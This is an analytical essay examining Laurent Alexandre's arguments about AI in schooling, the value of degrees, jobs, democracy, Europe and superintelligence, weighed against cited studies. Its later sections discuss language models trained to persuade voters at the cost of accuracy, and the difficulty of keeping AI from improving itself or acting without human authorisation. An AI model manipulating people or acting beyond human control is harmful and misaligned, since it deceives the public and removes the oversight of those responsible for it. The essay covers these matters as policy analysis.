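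Some of his evidence was weak. As an examiner for Polytechnique, he had seen Chinese and Vietnamese candidates overtake the French, and he credited their old-style schooling. But the few who travel that far to sit a French entrance exam are hardly typical of their schools. He also pointed to "tech-free" schools in Silicon Valley. Alexandre replied that such schools are rare and that people exaggerate their importance, which seems fair.

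Alexandre's broader reply was that he wanted children to know the AI tools, not to spend twelve hours a day on TikTok. He argued that every worker will have to use these tools, and that no sane employer will pay staff to spend three days on what GPT-5 does in seconds.

This is a good argument about adults, and Rey didn't dispute it. They disagree about ten-year-olds. Accountants will need AI at twenty-five, but that doesn't mean they should start using it at ten, any more than future drivers need to start driving at ten. Rey said he grew up without computers and had no trouble when they arrived. To answer this, Alexandre would have to show that early practice gives a lasting advantage. That is doubtful when the tools change every few months, and it is hard to reconcile with his own view that technical knowledge becomes outdated within five years.

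*(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative*, a teacher's essay on the website of a Swiss upper-secondary school, applies the same argument to Alexandre. While promoting his 2025 book, he said on the radio station Europe 1 that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. The teacher replies that Alexandre can judge ChatGPT's answers only because he went to school first.

The essay relies on a much-discussed MIT experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who had 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. About 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote accurately from what they had just written, against about 10% of those who worked unaided. In a last session people swapped conditions, and those who had begun unaided showed a burst of brain activity when they used ChatGPT. That fits Rey's order of things, but brain activity is not the same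 as learning, and only 18 people took part in that session.

Better evidence comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but then did 17% worse on an examination taken without it. A second version, which withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had prepared, improved practice even more and neither raised nor lowered examination scores. So Rey seems to be right about the chatbot that most children have at home, but wrong if he thinks the damage is unavoidable.

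### How literal is *Ne faites plus d'études*?

Alexandre wrote *Ne faites plus d'études* ("stop studying", 2025) with Olivier Babeau, a management professor at the University of Bordeaux. The two founded a think tank, the Institut Sapiens, with Dominique Calmels in 2017 (Babeau and Moukala Same, 2019). In the book, Alexandre and Babeau argue that a diploma no longer guarantees an income. They recommend replacing long degrees with self-teaching, very short courses and what they call "choreographic" mastery of several AIs.

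The subtitle, *Apprendre autrement à l'ère de l'IA* ("learning differently in the age of AI"), qualifies the title. Babeau qualified it further in a debate with teachers from the *classes préparatoires*, the intensive two-year courses that prepare students for the entrance examinations of France's selective *grandes écoles*. According to Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles*, an automatic summary of that debate, he presented the book as a case for lifelong learning and credited his own *classe préparatoire* with making him curious and rigorous. Someone suggested that the title could even be read as an invitation to take such a course. The summary also describes the title as a provocation, meant to make students think before they commit to a five-year degree.

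Alexandre told the Belgian journalist de Pape, in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, that universities are sending children to the slaughter, and that if he were eighteen he would found a start-up immediately. But he also complained that universities had admitted young people who were not clever enough or not brave enough to be there, which implies that he thinks others do belong.

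The authors object to long, unselective degrees whose value students take on trust, so the title isn't meant literally. In practice, they exempt the selective courses they took themselves. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but many eighteen-year-olds will see the book's cover and never hear the qualifications. Those with no selective course to fall back on have the most to lose by taking the advice literally.

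The book is also somewhat hard to reconcile with his 2023 position that broad general culture protects people from AI, because few people have acquired that culture from very short courses. The *classe préparatoire* teachers complained that the book hardly mentions their courses, which are among the places in France that still teach a bit of everything, and that it credits Twitch and TikTok with producing the winners who used to come from Sciences Po and HEC.

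### What AI tutors have done so far

Alexandre's programme needs AI to teach well. Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested whether it does, and they point in different directions.

The best result comes from Sierra Leone. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. A gain of that size would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. It is close to the average effect of human tutoring, which a 2024 review of trials by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan put at a little under 0.3. Google DeepMind equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress, but that comparison also reflects how little pupils there normally learn in a year. The company was also testing its own product. The stronger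 pupils gained most, as Rey had predicted when he said that such tools enrich the intellectually rich.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with a built-in AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those that Khan Academy produces without AI. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, although it was one click away.

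The third trial, reported in Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), compared sections of the same courses under 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Perhaps students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, as in Turkey, but the drop in grades alone can't establish that.

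The trials differ too much in country, age and subject for their results to be averaged. But the largest gain came where a teacher ran the sessions, and the Tennessee pupils, who could decide for themselves whether to use the tutor, mostly ignored it. This is a problem for the book's advice to self-teach. Before AI, people studying on their own also tended to drop out of online courses. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that only about 3% of people who signed up for free MIT and Harvard courses in 2017–18 finished them.

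Alexandre's latest position takes some account of this. In Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (2026), published on 10 November during a wave of protests by lycée pupils, he refuses to set school against AI. He calls AI the best teacher in the world, provided that we demand more of pupils. This condition matters a great deal because so far it is teachers who have demanded more of pupils, and someone has to.

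### Are the courses out of date?

*Ne faites plus d'études* conflates three claims that need different evidence: that university courses are out of date, that degrees no longer pay, and that young people would do better without them.

The complaint about courses is the easiest to accept. In *The Education-Innovation Gap* (2022), Barbara Biasi and Song Ma compared about 1.7 million course syllabuses with the research literature and found that many courses lag well behind current knowledge, though the lag was smaller at selective universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and courses can hardly have caught up with a technology that has moved so fast since.

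In November 2026, Alexandre told Colombain that university leaders discuss the future of French universities without mentioning AI, and that nobody tells students which occupations to prepare for. He called the country's "cowardice" towards lycée pupils and students catastrophic.

The charge that universities have been silent about AI is wrong. Alexandre's co-author works at the Université de Bordeaux, whose vice-president for AI, Xavier Blanc, describes in *L'IA a vraiment percuté nos pratiques d'enseignement* how the technology has affected teaching there and how the university means to respond. Collobert (2026), in *IA dans les universités*, staged a debate on whether French universities should resist AI or adapt to it. Having a vice-president for AI doesn't mean that the courses have changed, though, and Alexandre could fairly say that universities are still debating whether to adapt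 to AI long after their students did.

The most useful academic response concerns examinations. In *L'université à l'épreuve des machines*, Schnell (2026) argues that universities have long treated a finished text as proof that its author learned something, and that because of AI it no longer proves this. He proposes training judgement and testing it directly. If he is right, Alexandre has understated the problem, because employers can learn very little from a diploma that rests on essays a chatbot could have written. But this is a reason to change how universities examine people, and it doesn't settle whether people should attend.

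### Do degrees still pay?

So far, people with degrees still have lower unemployment and higher pay. Insee, the French statistics institute, found that in 2023, among people who had left education one to four years earlier, unemployment was 7% for those with at least a five-year degree and 42% for those with little or no diploma. More than ten years after leaving, the rates were 4% and 10%. The OECD's *Education at a Glance 2025* reports that graduates earn 54% more than people who stopped after upper secondary school, on average across its member countries.

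These gaps exaggerate what a degree would do for a given person. The 42% figure is for people who have at most the certificate French pupils take at about fifteen, but someone who followed Alexandre's advice would normally have the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving examination. Graduates also differ from other people in ability and family background. If intelligence decides who prospers, as Alexandre argues, many of them would have done well without a degree.

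One French study comes closer to isolating the effect of the diploma itself. Pouliquen (2026), in *Obtaining a qualification improves the chances of securing the most skilled jobs*, compared young people who obtained their highest qualification with others who reached the final year of the same course but left without it. At 26 or 27, graduates of *grandes écoles* and holders of the vocational *baccalauréat* had better access to employment than those who had left without the qualification. There was no significant difference for other qualifications, and the gain in pay was limited.

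This is the best evidence for Alexandre's claim that the diploma has lost its power, at least for an ordinary university degree, and it fits the exemption for selective schools fairly well. But both groups had done nearly all of the studying, so three or five years of study may still be worth a lot even if the certificate adds little.

Martinez (2026) finds in *Le sentiment d'être sur-diplômé chez les jeunes* that long courses of study in France mostly lead to jobs in the graduate's field and to higher positions. Martinez therefore considers another common argument, that graduates end up in jobs below their qualifications, partly misleading.

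All these figures describe people who chose their courses before ChatGPT, and Alexandre is talking about the future. The place to look for early signs is the first job, because juniors do much of the routine work that AI does well. The studies so far disagree:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations held their ground.
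- Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that American firms which adopted generative AI hired fewer juniors and kept their senior staff. Graduates of middling universities lost most, and those from the best and the weakest lost less.
- Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and found no effect on pay or hours, ruling out any average change above 1%.
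- Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed American workers, but a drop of about 14% in the rate at which the young found jobs in exposed occupations, which was only just statistically significant.

Firms are plausibly keeping the people they have and hiring fewer beginners. The Danish study could easily have missed this, because it mostly tracked people who already had jobs. There are other causes too, including higher interest rates in America. In France, Insee reports that unemployment among people who had recently left education fell by six points between 2015 and 2023, then rose to 15.5% in 2024, its first increase since 2020. *Les jeunes diplômés s'adaptent à la nouvelle donne du marché du travail* (Brillet, 2026) describes graduates who worry about AI while slower growth is also cutting recruitment.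 Most of the data predate the AI agents of 2026, so the effect may well be larger now.

### Would young people do better without one?

Even if AI eliminated the advantage of a degree, young people wouldn't necessarily benefit from skipping university. A self-taught eighteen-year-old who is good with AI would be looking for a first job in software, marketing or administration, where beginners are having trouble, and would compete with graduates who use the same tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found young people's employment growing in less exposed work, such as care. That would be a reason to train as a nursing assistant, which is not what the book recommends.

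People who dropped out of education in France also had more difficulty entering the job market, though dropping out may not have caused all of it. Vuillier-Devillers (2026), in *Entering the labour market was more difficult after dropping out of education*, notes that many who left for good did so for health, family or money reasons. Shorter vocational routes don't guarantee a job either. Sanchez (2026), in *Et si la voie professionnelle était la solution aux problèmes d'emploi*, counts nearly 500,000 young people who are very far from the job market, two thirds of them from the vocational track.

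Alexandre has a stronger case about students who enrol and fail. Marianne's *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup* (2026) calls failure in the first year of French higher education massive and blames it partly on too few students taking vocational courses. It denies, however, that universities are a factory for the unemployed. Students who fail after a year have lost time and perhaps confidence.

Two studies suggest, however, that weak students do gain from university. Seth Zimmerman (2014) compared school-leavers in Florida whose grades fell just above and just below the minimum for admission to a state university. Those who just got in were earning 22% more eight to fourteen years after leaving school. In France, Serena Canaan and Pierre Mouganie (2018) compared pupils who barely passed the *baccalauréat* at the first attempt with those who barely failed. Those who passed went on to better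 courses, though not longer ones, and earned about 12.5% more in their late twenties. Both studies concern the kind of students Alexandre thinks universities should have turned away. The returns may shrink as AI improves, but he would need evidence that they have already disappeared.

His view that education shouldn't stop at twenty-three has better support. Céreq (2026), a French research centre on training and employment, found that one in five of the young people who left education in 2017 obtained a new diploma or professional certificate within six years. This often improved their access to work, though the benefits varied widely. They learned later and in shorter stretches, much as he recommends, but they returned to education for a diploma or certificate.

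American technology executives are making a similar pitch. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Alex Karp of Palantir and the investor Peter Thiel are challenging the four-year degree and in some cases building alternatives. Deming, now a dean at Harvard, objected in the article that a company has an interest in training people for something very specific. Alexandre himself made this objection to narrow specialists in 2023, and it can also be made against very short courses.

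Alexandre would launch a start-up at eighteen, though he was about forty and had finished all his degrees when he launched Doctissimo. Azoulay and colleagues (2020) found that the founders of America's fastest-growing new companies were on average 45 when they started them. AI may lower that age, since one person can now build software that used to take a team.

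## What does he say about democracy, the state and superintelligence?

Alexandre thinks AI is weakening democracies, and that only leaders who understand the technology can save them. In 2019 he worried mostly about the companies and governments that control AI. By 2026 he also worried about AI itself and wanted limits on what it may do. Throughout, he has opposed leaving the race to build AI.

### How AI is supposed to undermine democracy

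In *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?*, Alexandre and Copé wrote separate texts. Alexandre argues in his that the internet, once expected to spread democracy, has become a tool of disinformation and police control. He says power now belongs to Washington and its technology giants on one side, and to the Chinese Communist Party and its giants on the other. He blames politicians for France's failure to react.

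Jean-François Copé, a former budget minister who had led the conservative UMP party, replies that politics must matter more than ever, because someone has to regulate humanity's new power over nature and itself. He wants specific measures on AI, genetic manipulation, embryo selection and connecting neurons to transistors. He and Alexandre both want politics to govern technology, but they disagree about whether the existing political class is capable of doing so.

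Alexandre (2019), in *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie*, argues that AI damages democracy partly through a vicious circle. AI favours people with strong conceptual intelligence and concentrates wealth around a few firms. The losers turn against elites and experts and vote for populists. Only brilliant politicians could regulate AI, he says, but angry voters demand lower pay for ministers and senior officials. The best people therefore go to work for the technology giants, and the state becomes even less able to regulate these companies.

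Some evidence supports the step from automation to populism. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that those more exposed to industrial robots gave more support to the radical right. Alexandre's claim about pay is weaker, because he does not say how many talented officials leave for technology companies, or whether they leave for the money.

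He also fears that technology companies and intelligence services will use AI to understand voters' brains and manipulate them. The best test so far partly supports him. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different language models. The models changed opinions, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade and telling it to pack its answers with information worked much better, but also made the answers less accurate. So a company may not need to know much about voters to manipulate them. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, which most voters never seek out.

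Alexandre claims that AI gives authoritarian regimes an economic advantage for the first time in modern history. He argues that AI depends on data about behaviour, and that a surveillance state collects more of it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found something close to this in China. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, the purchases reduced later protests, and the firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including for ordinary customers.

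Alexandre calls China's combination of technology and politics a dazzling success and says its long-term planning will outperform liberal democracy. But a government that nobody can vote out can also stick to its mistakes for a long time. China, for example, kept its one-child policy for about 35 years and now has a shrinking population.

He is less specific about remedies than about his fears. He wants new elites who think further ahead, a reinvented capitalism, and as much money for research on teaching as for research on cancer. He says that taxation, competition law and patent law no longer work in the AI economy, but doesn't say what should replace them.

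### Is Europe losing a technological war?

Alexandre has said for years that Europe is losing. He was already harshly critical of its lag in his interview with Miailhe (2018), *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*. In the 2023 edition of *La guerre des intelligences*, he compares Europe to Africa in the nineteenth century, when other powers divided it up, and writes that the great powers are holding a new Yalta conference with Europe on the menu. By the time he spoke to de Pape about his 2025 book, he was warning that Europe's marginalisation would be irreversible.

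He is right that Europe is far behind. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. His explanation, that Europe's main problem is a lack of the gigantic databases needed to train AI, is more doubtful. It was reasonable when AI mostly learned from photographs and clicks on a company's own platform. But companies trained large language models largely on text from the public web, which is why the French company Mistral, founded in 2023, could release a competitive model within months.

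Money and computing power have mattered more since then, even for a country with as much data as China. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. If computing power is the bottleneck, Europe needs chips, electricity and capital, and collecting more of its citizens' data won't help much.

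Alexandre applies the same reasoning to war. He thinks disarming in the age of AI would guarantee colonisation. He considers the slogan "no killer robots" suicidal, because by 2040 no parent will agree to send a child to fight machines. At the June 2023 colloquium, whose proceedings the Patriots for Europe Foundation published, he said that if France banned AI, its children would learn Mandarin as their first language and French as a regional option.

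This is a reasonable argument against France banning AI alone, since a country that gave up AI would still be affected by other countries' AI. It doesn't apply to a ban or limit that the United States and China also accepted.

He is not against all regulation either. He criticises Western governments for asking online platforms to police themselves, which he compares to making Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google the world's editors-in-chief. He would rather rely on journalists, and expects them to work with specialists to verify what is real as fakes improve.

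He also thinks the state should be obsessed with reducing differences in intelligence, and calls it obsolete to think the state should concentrate on justice and defence. Jehin asks who would then provide justice and defence. If robots did, a country would have to either buy them, and so depend on a supplier, or build and command its own, which is again a sovereign duty. Alexandre can hardly dismiss this objection, since the same book calls on the West to rearm.

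### Gods, useless people and a universal income

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a possible future in which a small elite upgrades itself into something like gods while most people become economically useless. He argues that modern states gave ordinary people votes, schools and hospitals partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines do both jobs, the elite may lose interest in everyone else.

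Alexandre borrows the terms "gods" and "useless" to describe what he says France must prevent. He told the Patriots for Europe Foundation colloquium that the answer to AI cannot be a society in which gods master it and abandon the useless. He calls a universal income a nightmare for the same reason. He says Silicon Valley, and Sam Altman in particular, plans to put everyone less intelligent than GPT-5 on an allowance.

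A universal income wouldn't create the caste of useless people that neither of them wants. If AI really left millions of people with nothing to sell, they would be worse off without the money. Alexandre seems to have accepted this in 2017, when he predicted a welfare payment for people AI had outclassed.

His worry that an allowance would leave people idle for life has only modest support. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. But jobs were still available to them, so the trial can't show how people would live if there were none, which is the case Alexandre has in mind.

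He proposes instead that everyone, at any age, learn as quickly as possible to complement AI. "We must gallop," he said, adding that we have no choice. This strategy would keep many people employed for a while, but it fails if AI eventually does the complementary work too, which he considers possible.

### Four scenarios for a nationalist audience

Alexandre told the colloquium that anyone who wants to think politically about AI needs an idea of where it might go. He set out four scenarios:

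1. AI hits a ceiling and improves little beyond GPT-4.
2. AI improves quickly but doesn't reach AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that surpasses humans in every dimension.
3. AI reaches AGI. He said experts favoured this scenario, and thought it was probably only a few years away.
4. Superintelligence arrives, millions of times more intelligent than a human brain.

Events have ruled out the first scenario, and the AI of late 2026 fits the second. The last two are not clearly distinct, because a machine that surpassed humans in every dimension would already be superhuman. The scenarios describe only how capable AI becomes, not whether people control it or which people do. Alexandre acknowledged part of this when he said that experts agreed on the speed of progress but not on whether it would bring a new Renaissance or a dystopia.

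To support the fourth scenario, he said Altman had the "absolute conviction" that superintelligence would arrive before 2032. But in *Governance of superintelligence*, published a month earlier, Altman and two colleagues had made the milder claim that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

The foundation of the European party to which the Rassemblement National belonged organised the colloquium, and Alexandre praised his hosts, saying that no French party thought more about AI. He thought the left feared a technology that might produce the growth it opposed, and that President Macron's supporters feared anxiety about AI would set off a second wave of yellow vest protests. He offered as proof that the Rassemblement National's leaders understood the revolution the fact that Jordan Bardella had raised his hand when asked who used GPT-4 every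 day.

Using a chatbot daily is a weak test of whether someone understands AI, and the comparison with Macron is unfair. Macron had announced a €1.5 billion AI plan in 2018, and Mathilde Androuët, who opened the colloquium, mentioned further investments Macron had just announced, though she doubted they would change much. Alexandre also adapted his vocabulary to his audience. He spoke of a "great cognitive replacement", a play on the far-right theory that immigrants are replacing Europeans, and specified that he meant replacement by machines. But he had made much the same case to readers of a centre-left magazine four years earlier, so his alarm about AI doesn't depend on the audience.

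### Who should govern in 2027?

*IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (2026) applies these arguments to the presidential election of spring 2027. Alexandre argues that superintelligence will arrive during the next president's term, which ends in 2032, and that France is in denial. He told Colombain that the country must dismiss all senior civil servants who don't understand AI, including ministers, prefects, ambassadors and the rectors who run regional education.

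A president could do much of this quickly. A French government can remove prefects, ambassadors and rectors from their posts at any time, although career officials keep their civil service rank. It would be harder to decide who understands AI. Alexandre complains that many politicians just repeat their advisers' notes, and that others understand the issue but avoid it because it frightens voters. A test of knowledge would identify only the first group. It could also give a new government an excuse to remove officials it disliked for other reasons.

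Alexandre says that, rationally, AI could govern better than politicians, just as it sometimes outdoes doctors. But doctors and patients mostly agree on what counts as better, while people who vote for different parties often don't. No amount of intelligence can settle how much a country should tax inheritance or how many immigrants it should admit. Copé's 2019 reply, that politics must decide what humanity does with its new powers, applies here too.

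Alexandre himself would not hand power to AI, for another reason. He calls AI an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, and says putting it in charge would be extremely dangerous. He proposes that AI should not improve itself without control or make decisions without our authorisation.

He has become more alarmed since 2023, when he described the mood around AI as "hysteria" that prevented a reasonable debate. His example was the 22-word statement in which Altman, Bill Gates and others called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 he and four others contributed to Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026). The 10% in that headline isn't his estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment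 research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In his interview with Colombain, Alexandre called the danger extreme but gave no odds.

### Will AI surpass nearly everyone in 2027?

Colombain quotes Alexandre as saying that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027, but in his longer answer Alexandre says nearly all humans. Surpassing all humans would require AI to beat the best person in every field. If we go by the verbal IQ Alexandre credited to GPT-4 in 2023, AI surpassed nearly all humans years ago.

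He rightly points to mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. No human mathematician could work on so many problems, though a success rate of about 9% may sound low.

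Other abilities are less even. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts did. Yet on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a test of choosing the better of two AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated it for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models did about as well as guessing and one did worse. GPT-6.2 Astra also failed 39 of 100 attempts to carry out tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*

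Most forecasters expect the stronger version later than Alexandre does:

- Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task. Together they gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.
- The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, said 2047.
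- The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). His median date for full automation was 2040.
- Patel, a podcaster who used to expect a longer wait, now thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He explained the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026).

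The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematics results, so some members would probably choose earlier dates now. But 2027 still looks too early for AI to surpass everyone at everything.

A one-in-five chance that AI will outclass every human expert before 2029 would be enough to support Alexandre's political argument that the next president should prepare for it, just as governments prepare for pandemics that may not come. The phrase "last chance" is harder to defend, because if Erdil's median date is right, France will elect presidents in 2032 and 2037 before full automation arrives.

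### Could anyone enforce his limits?

Alexandre's first limit, on self-improvement, seems to conflict with his warnings against falling behind. Using AI to help design its successor may be the fastest way to build a better AI, so a country that restricted this could fall behind one that didn't.

The two positions are compatible if the United States and China accept the same limit and can check each other. Alexandre had already written in his 2017 book that humanity would have to set a maximum speed for deploying AI, but he doubted that it would succeed, because people would want the benefits. In 2026 he says the debate is only beginning, and he names no treaty, inspector or penalty.

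France could not impose the limit alone, since most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. It has some leverage through the EU, whose AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of human control among those risks. Europe therefore has more influence than Alexandre suggests when he describes it as on the menu. But a regulator can only demand methods of control that exist, and according to Axios, Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

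The second limit, on deciding without authorisation, is also difficult, because companies use AI agents so that nobody has to approve each step. A manager who must authorise hundreds of actions a day will soon stop checking them, and if AI is more intelligent than nearly all humans, even a careful manager may not be able to tell a good decision from a bad one. The limit could still work for a few grave decisions, such as firing a weapon.

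This is where Alexandre's earlier writing is most awkward for him. In 2023 he called it suicidal to campaign against killer robots, which their opponents define as machines that choose whom to kill without a human's authorisation. He could make an exception for war, but then his rule would not cover the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).
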